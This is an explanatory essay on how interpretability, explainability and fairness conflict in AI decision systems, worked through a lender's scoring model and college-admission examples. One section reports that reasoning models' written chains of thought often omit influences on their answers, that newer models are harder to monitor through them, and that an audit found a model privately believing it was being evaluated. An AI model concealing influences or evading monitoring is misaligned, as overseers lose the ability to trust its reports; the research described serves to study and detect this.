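# Interpretability, explainability and fairness in AI: how they conflict and how designers should prioritise them

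## What are interpretability, explainability and fairness in an AI system?

Regulators, companies and the public ask for interpretability, explainability and fairness in AI systems that judge people, such as those that help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. Roughly, a system is interpretable if a person can follow how it works, explainable if a person can get reasons for its decisions, and fair if it does not wrongly disadvantage anyone. Most published sets of principles for responsible AI include several such properties. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) catalogued ten tensions and other interactions among these properties in *Implementing Responsible AI*, and warned that developers who run into a tension may favour one principle without working out how this weakens the others.

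### A lender and its model

A lender might have records of many thousands of past loans. Each record lists facts about the borrower, such as income, debts and payment history (the features), and whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm searches the records for patterns that separate borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted. It produces a model, a rule that takes a new applicant's features and returns a score. The lender then sets a cutoff and approves every applicant whose score reaches it.

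The model can be very small. Here is an invented one with six lines and a cutoff of 60 points:

| Feature of the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| No missed payment in the past two years | 30 |
| Uses less than half of the available credit | 20 |
| Income of £35,000 or more | 15 |
| Three years or more with the same employer | 15 |
| Oldest credit account at least five years old | 10 |
| At most two credit applications in the past six months | 10 |

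A hypothetical applicant has a clean payment record, an old account and one recent credit application, earns £30,000, uses 70 per cent of the available credit and changed jobs last year. The applicant scores 50, and the lender refuses the loan. Anyone with the table can check the sum. Models like this are called risk scores, and *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) describes them as designed for a human to compute.

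Real scoring tables can be short. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, derived a five-line table from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. More points mean higher risk. The table adds 9 points for any past delinquency and up to 15 for heavy use of revolving credit, subtracts 2 for being 52 or older, and makes small adjustments for other loans. A total of 9 or less corresponds to a 2.8 per cent risk of serious delinquency, and a total of 25 or more to 90 per cent. A lender who tolerates a 10 per cent risk would flag everyone with 10 points or more. Anyone who reads the table can also see that age affects the score, and can object to that.

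The alternative is a model that nobody can work through by hand. Gradient boosting, a common choice for credit data, builds hundreds of small decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of yes/no tests on the features that ends in a number. The algorithm fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and the score is the sum of the numbers from all the trees. Because each tree can test several features, it is hard to gauge what any one feature contributed, as *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) points out. The payment-fraud model in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) has 250 trees, each up to six tests deep, over 87 features, so it can have as many as 16,000 endpoints.

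Such a model is a black box. Rudin (2018) uses the term in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* for secret models as well as complicated ones, so even the six-line table is a black box to an applicant if the lender keeps it secret. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026) report in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* that points-based scorecards remain the default in regulated retail lending, and note that a boosted model has no table of coefficients to show a regulator.

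### Explanations after the fact

A lender that uses a black-box model can still give reasons for its decisions by generating them with a separate method after the model returns a score. These reasons are called post-hoc explanations, and two kinds are common in lending.

A feature attribution divides an applicant's score, or the difference between that score and a comparison score, among the features. The refused applicant learns from it which facts counted against them and by how much. Under the six-line table, they lost 20 points on credit use and 15 each on income and time in the job.

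When a model has hundreds of trees, nobody can read each feature's share of the output directly from them, so a method has to estimate it. The best-known method, SHAP, measures how much the model's expected output changes when a feature becomes known, and averages that change over the orders in which the features could become known (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*).

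The main reason for an applicant's low credit score depends on whom the applicant is compared with. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 per cent of their revolving credit. Compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the delinquency was the leading reason for the low score. When the same model compared the same applicant with passing applicants who had similar delinquency histories and used 27 per cent of their credit on average, credit use became the leading reason. A lender who sends out "the main reason" for a refusal has therefore already chosen a comparison group.

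A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the applicant's features that would have turned the refusal into an approval. The applicant with 50 points learns that they would have got the loan with an income of £35,000 if everything else had stayed the same.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, using a loan as their example. It appeals to lenders because it discloses nothing about the model's inner workings. There are usually several counterfactuals. The same applicant could also have been approved by cutting credit use below half, or by having stayed three years in the job, which are very different pieces of advice. Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change that would alter the outcome, but add that several varied counterfactuals may be more helpful than the closest one,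 since some features are easier to change than others.

### Measuring fairness

Checking whether the lender treats groups alike requires more than one applicant's file. In an invented example, 100 people apply from each of two groups. One group, Group D, is protected, which means that law or ethics forbids wrongfully disadvantaging people based on an attribute its members share, such as sex or race.

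| | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Approved | 54 | 30 |
| Approved and would repay | 48 | 28 |

Statistical parity requires equal approval rates across groups. The lender approves 54 per cent of Group A and 30 per cent of Group D, a parity gap of 24 points. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines another measure, equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among the people in each group who would repay. The lender approves 48 of the 60 such people in Group A (80 per cent) and 28 of the 40 in Group D (70 per cent). This opportunity gap of 10 points is less than half the parity gap.

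In practice, the second row of the table is partly guesswork, because a lender normally observes repayment only for the loans it made. Removing sex or race from the data does not fix either gap, because other features can often act as proxies for them.

Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) requires that any two individuals who are similar for the purpose of the task receive similar treatment. Procedural fairness concerns how a lender reaches and explains decisions. Popoola and Sheppard illustrate it with two loan applicants identical except for their group. Both get the loan, so no measure of outcomes would show a difference, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income.

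These measures can conflict whenever repayment rates differ between groups. Suppose the lender could predict repayment perfectly and approved exactly the people who would repay, 60 in Group A and 40 in Group D. The opportunity gap would be zero, but the parity gap would still be 20 points. To reach parity at 50 approvals each, the lender would have to refuse ten repayers in Group A and approve ten defaulters in Group D. This would create an opportunity gap of 17 points, because 50 of 60 repayers would be approved in Group A and 40 of 40 in Group D. Hardt and colleagues criticise statistical parity for ruling out even a perfect predictor. They also note that a lender could satisfy it by choosing qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match.

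The trouble is not peculiar to statistical parity. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three other conditions on a score that estimates the probability of repayment:

- Among people in either group with a score of, say, 0.7, seven in ten should repay (calibration).
- Repayers should have the same average score in both groups.
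- Defaulters should have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that all three can hold together only if the groups have equal repayment rates or the model predicts perfectly. In the invented example, calibration forces the average score to equal the repayment rate, which is 0.6 in Group A and 0.4 in Group D. Let *x* be the average score of repayers and *y* that of defaulters, with each the same in both groups. Then 0.6*x* + 0.4*y* = 0.6, and 0.4*x* + 0.6*y* = 0.4. The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which is perfect prediction. Any imperfect score for these groups must therefore break at least one of the conditions, and somebody has to choose which.

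### Who wants what

Developers mostly want explanations to help them find faults in a model. In the interviews for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), the most common users of explanations were people debugging a model. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) also gives quality assurance as developers' main motive. If the lender's model relies on the time of day people apply, for example, a developer will want to know whether that is a real signal or a quirk of the records.

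Loan officers oversee the system and need to know when to overrule it. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality* (Cresswell, 2025) notes that an explanation lets them compare the model's reasons with their own expertise. An interpretable model also shows them what the score leaves out. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Its score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this.

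Wachter and colleagues list three uses of an explanation for applicants: understanding the decision, contesting it, and learning what to change before trying again. People may want more than that. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study that let laypeople ask their own questions about automated decision systems, highlights information about the intention behind a system, which neither an attribution nor a counterfactual provides. Applicants also have an interest in fair treatment, but they cannot easily check it, because nobody can detect a 10-point opportunity gap from a single refusal letter.

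That check falls to regulators and auditors, who can demand figures for all applicants and also want records. In the fraud case in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space*, compliance officers and regulators ask for tamper-evident logs from which they can reconstruct any blocking decision, while the analysts who review flagged payments want quick feature-level reasons. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) argues more generally that the formality auditors need may conflict with the simplicity end users want. A lender who promises an explanation may therefore need to write different ones for different audiences.

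### Accuracy, the fourth objective

The lender also wants borrowers to repay. Most of the conflicts among the other three objectives arise from the need for accuracy, the share of decisions that turn out right. In the invented figures, the lender makes the right decision for 168 of 200 applicants, or 84 per cent. If accuracy did not matter, the lender could approve everybody. That rule is simple, can be explained in one sentence, and satisfies statistical parity and equal opportunity exactly, but it would also lend to all 100 people who will not repay.

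Fairness constraints usually reduce accuracy somewhat. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) used US credit-score data to measure how much accuracy is lost when approvals and refusals are made equally reliable for white and black applicants. Accuracy fell from 88.19 to 86.76 per cent, or about 14 more wrong decisions per thousand. Refusals also became less reliable for both groups, as the share of refused applicants who would have repaid rose from 20 per cent in one group and 13 per cent in the other to 23 per cent in both.

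Researchers disagree more about how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. In Kanziga and colleagues' results, a boosted model's AUC was about 0.056 higher than a scorecard's on Taiwanese default data, but only 0.019 higher on East African data about who holds a bank account. Rudin argues that with meaningful, well-prepared features there is often no significant difference, and that a readable model helps its builders find errors in the data, which can improve accuracy more than switching to a more sophisticated algorithm. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) report that their interpretable credit model is as accurate as neural networks. Chi and Birbil found no statistically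 significant difference in AUC between their short tables and the alternatives, including boosting, though eight datasets are few for such a test. The loss seems to depend on the data, and a lender can measure it by fitting both kinds of model to its own loans.

### Working definitions

A model is interpretable if a person can follow its own workings from the input features to the output. Designers often measure this by sparsity, meaning how few features, rules or nodes the model has, although Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) concede in *SoK* that a "reasonable size" is ill-defined. A system is explainable if a particular audience can get an account of why it gave an output, whether from the model itself or from a post-hoc method. It is fair if it does not wrongly disadvantage individuals or protected groups, and testing this requires choosing a specific measure of fairness first. Researchers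 dispute the definitions of interpretability and explainability. Ferry and colleagues treat the two under one heading, while Rudin distinguishes sharply between a model that people can read and a black box with an explanation attached.

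## How does explainability differ from interpretability, and when do they conflict?

Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, found three positions in the literature on how interpretability relates to explainability: that a model must be interpretable before anyone can explain its results, that explainability is the more demanding property, and that the two words mean the same thing. Whether the two can conflict depends on which definition a designer accepts.

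### Rival definitions

Rudin puts interpretability first. An interpretable model's explanation is part of the model, so it matches what the model computes. In the lender's six-line table, for example, "you lost 20 points for credit use" is one of the lines. A lender with 250 trees and a post-hoc method has only an approximation of what its model computes, which Rudin would rather call a summary of predictions than an explanation. Zhong lists Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) under the same view, but it fits poorly because Lipton describes transparency and post-hoc explanation as competing notions of interpretability.

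Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) reverse the order in *Explaining Explanations*. They hold that every explainable model is interpretable, but some interpretable models are not explainable. They call a description interpretable if it is simple enough for its user to understand. Explainability also requires completeness, meaning that people can use the description to anticipate what the system will do, question it and audit it. Suppose the lender sums up its 250 trees as "we refuse people who use most of their credit". By their definitions, this summary is interpretable because everyone understands it, but the system is not explainable, because the model approves some heavy users and refuses some light ones, and nobody could work out which from the summary.

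Other researchers treat the words as synonyms. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) describe a difference between them but say they will use them interchangeably, as much of the literature does. Under that usage, a lender that adds feature attributions to a boosted model may advertise the model as interpretable, which Rudin would call false. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) criticise the same looseness in European law and argue that it creates a liability risk. In practice, a lender required to be "interpretable" cannot tell whether it must replace its model or buy an explanation tool.

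Standards bodies define these terms differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of the system's output in the context of its intended purpose. The contents of the 250 trees would then fall under explainability, while knowing that 50 points is below the cutoff, and that the lender therefore expects too high a risk of default, would fall under interpretability. This nearly reverses Rudin's usage. The international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) defines explainability as the ability to express the important factors behind a result in a way humans can understand. A list of main reasons could meet that definition even if nobody can follow the model.

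Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that the debate has confused explaining with understanding. They draw on a standard account in the philosophy of science, in which people explain an event by deducing it from law-like rules and particular facts. The lender can do this for any refusal by listing the 250 trees, the applicant's 87 features, the number each tree returns, the sum and the cutoff. More trees would only make the deduction longer. Erasmus and colleagues argue that complexity does not prevent explanations that cite statistical laws, causal processes or mechanisms either, and conclude that even a neural network is explainable, however complex. Complexity does make an explanation harder to understand, and some readers will understand it better than others.

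Interpretation is a separate step in which people turn an explanation into one that is easier to understand. One method is to cover fewer cases. For example, Erasmus and colleagues imagine a network that has learned to return the absolute value of a number. For positive inputs, the rule "the output equals the input" is simpler than the general rule and exactly right. Another method is to replace the model with a simpler approximation. Many post-hoc methods do both.

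Some philosophers object that an account nobody understands is not an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues reply that people must have an explanation before they can understand it, so failing to understand an account doesn't show that it isn't an explanation. They may be right about what the word means, but an applicant who can't understand a printout of 250 decision trees is no better off than one who receives no explanation.

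The accounts give different verdicts on three things the lender might do:

| | Publish the six-line table | Use 250 trees and send a one-line reason | Publish all 250 trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin | Interpretable, and its own explanation | A black box with a summary attached | Still a black box |
| Gilpin and colleagues | Understandable and largely complete | Understandable but incomplete | Complete but not understandable |
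| Erasmus and colleagues | Explained and easy to understand | Explainable, with a simpler version on offer | Explained but not understood |

If explainability and interpretability are synonyms, they cannot conflict. Erasmus and colleagues also see no conflict, because they hold that complexity never makes anything less explainable. Rudin sees none within a single model, since an interpretable model explains itself, but she does see two research programmes competing for the same effort. Gilpin and colleagues find a conflict in every explanation, because making it understandable means making it less complete. Both conflicts are real if interpretability means that people can follow the model and explainability means that an audience can get reasons.

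### The case against explaining black boxes

If a simple explanation matched a black box perfectly, the lender could use the explanation as its model instead. Rudin argues that if the lender still needs the black box, the explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and people cannot trust explanations that are wrong that often, or the model behind them.

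An explanation that disagrees with the model in 10 per cent of all cases can be wrong for a much larger share of refusals. Say the model refuses 3,000 of 10,000 applicants, and the explanation is a short rule that reproduces the model's decision for 9,000 of the 10,000. If the 1,000 mismatches are spread evenly across all applicants, the rule would have approved 300 of the refused applicants. If all the mismatches are refusals, it would have approved 1,000 of them, or one in three.

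The lender can easily catch these mismatches by running both the rule and the model on every file, and can withhold the explanation whenever they disagree. An explanation that matches the model's decision but gives the wrong reasons is much harder to catch. Rudin's example is COMPAS, the US courts' risk tool. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Similarly, a lender's explanation could cite an applicant's postcode when the model had used income, and still match nearly every decision.

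An explanation also leaves the complicated model and its practical faults in place. COMPAS, for example, needs more than 130 entries per person, and Rudin notes that if clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, more than half the forms will contain an error. If errors are independent, 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one, compared with 6 per cent of forms with six entries. An explanation that lists only the top few factors gives nobody a reason to check the other entries.

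Rudin's larger complaint is that designers stop trying to build interpretable models. They assume that accuracy requires complexity, and their training and software are geared towards black boxes. Companies also have a commercial motive to sell black boxes. Rudin reports that COMPAS predicts rearrest no better than a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes, but a company would struggle to charge for rules that anyone can copy. Post-hoc explanations let a company answer demands for reasons while keeping its product secret.

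*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) had already argued the opposite: that restricting designers to interpretable models is often a severe limitation, and that methods which work on any black box leave them free to change the model or the form of explanation. A lender could replace its 250 trees next year and keep the same style of letter. But Ribeiro and colleagues also accept that an interpretable model is preferable when it is equally accurate, and sometimes even when it is less accurate. So much of the disagreement is about how often interpretable models are less accurate. Rudin reports never having met a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. She describes a project on failures in New York's electrical grid in which the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent, while correcting the data, with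 the help of models the team could read, improved it significantly. That is good evidence for records with well-defined features, like a lender's, and weaker evidence for images or free text.

Another reply is that an explanation can leave things out without being false. Rudin's argument is about explanations that imitate the whole model, whereas a counterfactual only states a change that would have led to a different decision. "With an income of £35,000 you would have been approved" can be exactly true of a model made of 250 trees, and the lender can check it by rerunning the model with that income.

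Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give a way to work out how much an applicant learns from a true statement like that. The applicant starts with every model they consider possible. The refusal rules out the models that would have decided otherwise, and the explanation rules out those for which it would not hold. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if, for at least some random samples of other cases, the remaining models allow fewer combinations of decisions than before.

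They proved that common explanations fail this test when the recipient can assume nothing about the model's complexity. SHAP attributions fail if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Counterfactuals fail if it could be any differentiable function, because there is no limit on how sharply its output can change. Suppose the lender found the £35,000 counterfactual by a quick search, with no guarantee that it was the nearest one. A model whose output changes sharply enough could approve the applicant at £35,000 and refuse them at £36,000, so the recipient can't infer the decision at any other income. The same methods become informative once the recipient knows that the trees are shallow, or that a small change in the features can change the score only slightly.

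This supports Rudin up to a point, because post-hoc explanations are most useful when the model is already fairly simple. But that can mean limiting the model's depth or how sharply its scores change, which is much less strict than requiring a six-line table. The lender in the example could disclose that it uses 250 trees with at most six tests each, so its applicants would already know something about the model. The test is also pass or fail, so it does not measure how much an applicant gains. Günther and colleagues add that uninformative explanations may not be a big problem for developers who are debugging a model. They are a bigger problem for people who expect to rely on them in a legal dispute.

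### Full accounts and useful ones

An accurate explanation can still be useless to the person receiving it. Gilpin and colleagues give the example of a widely used image-recognition network with about 50 million parameters, which performs about ten billion operations to classify one picture. A list of those operations would be a complete explanation, but it would be too long for anyone to read.

In lending, this problem arises even with much smaller models. Suppose a refused applicant scores 40 points below the average approved applicant. A feature attribution assigns 16 of those points to credit use, 9 to income, 5 to time in the job and the remaining 10 to 84 other features. A letter that mentions only credit use explains 16 of the 40 points. Giving the top three reasons would explain 30, and a full list would have 87 entries, many of them tiny. The shortest letter is the easiest to act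 on, but an applicant who pays off a credit card because of it may be refused again.

Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to build trust with a simplified description whose limits the user cannot understand, and worse if the designer has tuned it to hide something undesirable. They also repeat a warning that people who rate explanations tend to prefer simple ones, so relying on their ratings may produce a persuasive system instead of a transparent one. Asking applicants which letter they like best is therefore a poor test. Gilpin and colleagues recommend offering explanations at several levels of detail, so that readers can trade simplicity for completeness. For the lender, this could mean a short letter with the full attribution available on request.

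Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, judge an interpretation by the model's predictive accuracy, by descriptive accuracy (how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned), and by its relevance to a particular human audience. An attribution can do well on the first two and still fail on relevance if it refers to engineered features that mean nothing to a borrower.

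An interpretable model reduces this problem but does not remove it. In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point out that a complete explanation, which they take to include the training data, would usually be too much for a person to understand, even for an interpretable model. Anyone can see that the six-line table gives 20 points for low credit use, but to find out why it gives 20 and not 15, they would need the learning algorithm and many thousands of loan records.

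People may also do worse at some tasks when they can see how a model works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a series of experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Participants saw a model with either two features or eight, with its internal workings either shown or hidden. The models were functionally identical, so any difference came from the presentation.

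Participants who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, and the researchers suspect information overload. Although the study used apartment prices rather than loans and the participants were not loan officers, the result casts doubt on a common argument for interpretable models, that staff who can see the workings will know when to overrule them. A lender who wants officers to catch errors should test whether the display helps.

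### Language models that give their own reasons

Language models can produce a fluent reason for almost any decision. A lender could give a model an applicant's file and ask for a recommendation with reasons. The reasons would be easy to understand, but the model generates them just as it generates any other text, so they may not describe the computation that led to the recommendation.

Many current models also write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether this text reveals what influenced the answer. They asked models questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.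 A hiring system with similar omissions could give neutral-sounding reasons for a biased decision.

Other tests give very different figures. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and looked for contradictory answers that were each supported by a plausible argument. They put the rate at 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini, but at only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks almost perfectly faithful on this test, which detects contradictions, but mostly unfaithful on the hint test, which detects influences that the text leaves out. For a refused borrower, an omitted influence is probably the more serious failure, and reading the letter carefully will not reveal it.

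These models are old, and the written reasoning of newer ones may be less revealing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The reasons a model writes down may still be true, but if it can use steps without writing them down, people have less reason to assume that the written steps are complete.

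Researchers have therefore tried to read the model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Anthropic explains that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the researchers could not check the descriptions directly. Instead, they judged each description by how accurately the second copy could rebuild the activation. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they used the method to find cases in which, by their account, Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

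The descriptions are also post-hoc explanations, so Rudin's objection applies to them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness. A description could contain enough detail to rebuild the numbers and still make false claims, which is one reason it matters that they corroborated their audit findings with independent methods. Lindsey reports that fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translations in production, though Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

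A lender can avoid most of this difficulty by using the language model only to put the reasons for a decision into readable English. The scoring model makes the decision, and a separate calculation identifies the reasons. Zhong's framework requires this kind of separation, in which the step that words an explanation may select and present recorded claims but may not quietly add new ones. Someone still has to check the letters, because the language model can add a reason that was not in the record.

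### Where each helps the other

The six-line table lets the lender give faithful explanations with almost no extra work. The applicant with 50 points missed three lines, and any one of them would have been enough, so the lender can list every minimal counterfactual. A lender could not be sure of listing them all for a model with 87 features and 250 trees.

The letter still needs careful wording, because the points describe how the model works, which may differ from what makes people repay. Mumuni and Mumuni warn that when features are correlated, the weights in a simple model no longer show what each feature contributes separately. If heavy credit users also tend to miss payments, the 20 points for credit use partly depend on how many points the algorithm gave to payment history. The applicant can trust that the lender's rule assigns 20 points to credit use, but should not take that number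 as a measure of how much a lower balance would improve their chances of repaying.

Some designs between the table and an unrestricted black box make post-hoc methods work better. Rudin describes interpretability as a spectrum that includes lightly constrained models, such as those where raising a particular feature can only raise the score. If the lender guarantees that a higher income never counts against anyone, the £35,000 counterfactual becomes much more useful, because the applicant can infer that £36,000 would also have been enough.

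Explanations can also help build interpretable models. Rudin accepts using black boxes to find out what accuracy is achievable, provided they are not the final product. A lender could fit a boosted model for this purpose, use feature attributions to find which of its 87 features matter, and build a short table from those. Converting a black box automatically is less promising. Gilpin and colleagues describe a method that turns a neural network into a decision tree that follows it closely, but the tree can be very large. A fresh table is more likely to stay small, because there are often many different models with almost equal accuracy (called the Rashomon set), and some of them may be simple. If the table does as well as the boosted model on new applicants, the lender can stop using the boosted model and no longer has to explain it.

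## Does requiring a simple model make decisions less fair?

If the lender replaces its 250 trees with the six-line table, anyone can check the new rule for bias, but its decisions may be less fair. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) agree that simple rules may be easier to audit. But they prove that, when one group is disadvantaged, a decision-maker with a simple rule could always switch to a more complicated one that picks better applicants and picks more applicants from the disadvantaged group. How much this should worry a lender depends on how much worse the simple rule is, and on whether the law allows the more complicated one.

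### Rules that average unlike people

Kleinberg and Mullainathan consider a decision-maker who has fewer places than applicants and admits those with the highest scores. Each applicant has a list of yes/no features and belongs to an advantaged Group A or a disadvantaged Group D. A function *f* gives each applicant's true value to the decision-maker, such as their chance of repaying a loan. It depends only on the features, so two people with the same features have the same *f* whatever their group.

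Group D is disadvantaged because the features that go with a high *f* are rarer in it. Formally, for any two combinations of features, the one with the higher *f* must have more members of Group A per member of Group D.

A simplified rule sorts applicants into cells and gives everyone in a cell the same score, their average *f*. The rule is simple if each cell fixes the values of some features and ignores the rest, and if at least one cell contains people with different values of *f*. A lender creates cells like these when it drops a feature or uses a short decision tree, in which each endpoint is a cell.

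Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare rules on efficiency, the average *f* of the people admitted, and equity, the share of them who come from Group D. One rule strictly improves on another if it is at least as good on both measures for every possible number of places, and better on both for at least one number. The other rule is then Pareto-dominated, and nobody who cares only about efficiency and equity has a reason to keep it.

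Their own illustration is a college that stops reading application essays. Here is an invented version with 200 applicants, who each pass or fail an exam and an essay:

| Passed | True value *f* | Group A | Group D | Group A members per Group D member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam and essay | 10 | 40 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Exam only | 6 | 30 | 15 | 2.0 |
| Essay only | 4 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 0 | 10 | 55 | 0.2 |

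The last column falls as *f* falls, so Group D is disadvantaged in the required sense. If the college drops the essay, the top cell is the 95 people who passed the exam. Their average value is 8.1, and 26 per cent of them belong to Group D. The other 105 people have an average value of 1.5. The college can no longer tell the people in the top cell apart, so it has to fill its 50 places from that cell at random.

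### Why a better rule always exists

The college can do better by taking the ten Group D applicants who passed both tests out of the top cell and ranking them first. With ten places, everyone it admits has a value of 10 and comes from Group D. It fills any further places from the other 85 people who passed the exam, whose average value is 7.9 and 18 per cent of whom are in Group D. With 50 places, the average value of those admitted rises from 8.1 to 8.3, and Group D's share rises from 26 to 34 per cent. Both figures are higher than under the exam-only rule for any number of places below 95, at which point the two rules admit the same people.

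Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that every simple rule has a strict improvement of this kind, which the decision-maker can make by moving a few people in the ranking. Suppose a cell contains both groups. If every combination of features found among its Group A members also occurs among its Group D members, then some of the strongest people in the cell belong to Group D, and the decision-maker can rank a few of them higher. If Group A members have combinations that Group D members lack, the decision-maker can rank a few of the weakest Group A members lower.

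The hard case is a rule under which no cell averages members of Group A with members of Group D. The proof shows that any such rule must give some combination of features a higher score in Group A than in Group D. The decision-maker can correct this unjustified difference by moving a few people with that combination to a higher cell, a lower cell or a new shared cell.

### How simplifying makes group membership useful

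When the college uses both tests, knowing an applicant's group adds no information about their value, because people with the same results have the same value. Once it drops the essay, group membership helps predict the missing result. Among people who passed the exam, 40 of 70 in Group A also passed the essay, compared with 10 of 25 in Group D. Their average value is therefore 8.3 in Group A and 7.6 in Group D.

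A college that cares only about quality now has a reason to rank all the Group A exam passers first. If it had 70 places or fewer, it would admit nobody from Group D, and an applicant from Group D who passed both tests would lose out to one from Group A who failed the essay. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that every group-blind rule that averages people with different values of *f* creates the same incentive. Adding group membership to such a rule raises efficiency and lowers equity.

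Group membership can even be a better guide to an applicant's suitability than a real qualification. In their example, an applicant is suitable if they have at least two of three qualifications. Nine in ten members of Group A and one in ten members of Group D have each qualification, independently of the others. The groups are equally large, and a decision-maker who can admit half the applicants can check only one fact about each. If it checks one qualification and admits the applicants who have it, 91 per cent of those admitted will be suitable, compared with 97 per cent if it checks only group membership and admits Group A.

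Some evidence suggests that employers respond to this incentive. Several US localities barred employers from asking job applicants about criminal records, partly to help applicants who had them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a large field experiment by Agan and Starr, who found that racial disparities in callbacks grew significantly after such policies took effect. One explanation is that employers who could no longer see the record used race as a substitute.

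### A better rule that the law may forbid

The rule that beat the exam-only rule used both the essay and group membership. If Group D is a protected group, the law may forbid using group membership, and in this example no group-blind rule beats the exam-only rule. With 95 places, the exam-only rule already admits the 95 most valuable applicants, so a rival rule must admit the same people and can only change their order. A college that ignores group membership can raise quality only by ranking people who passed both tests ahead of those who passed only the exam. Group D makes up 20 per cent of the people who passed both and 33 per cent of those who passed only the exam, so any gain in quality reduces its share.

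With 50 places, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Uses group membership | Average value | Share from Group D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam only | No | 8.1 | 26% |
| Exam only, Group A passers first | Yes | 8.3 | 0% |
| Ten strongest in Group D first, then other exam passers | Yes | 8.3 | 34% |
| Exam and essay, ranked by *f* | No | 10.0 | 20% |

The last row reflects a general pattern. Under the disadvantage condition, Group D always makes up the smallest proportion of the people with the highest *f*. Ranking people by *f* alone therefore gives Group D the smallest share that any group-blind ranking could give it. A lender that replaced a crude table with a perfect group-blind model, and made the same number of loans, would lend to better borrowers and to fewer people from Group D. Equity in this sense is close to statistical parity, and the conclusion could differ under equal opportunity.

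Kleinberg and Mullainathan give several reasons for allowing group membership in their model. A decision-maker who knew *f* would gain no efficiency from also knowing group membership, so their improved rules use it mainly to repair the harm that simplifying did to Group D. The groups may also differ in something that decision-makers already lawfully consider, such as where people grew up. And legislators deciding whether to forbid the use of an attribute need to know what would be lost under the ban. These are good reasons for studying such rules, but they don't help a lender already subject to a ban.

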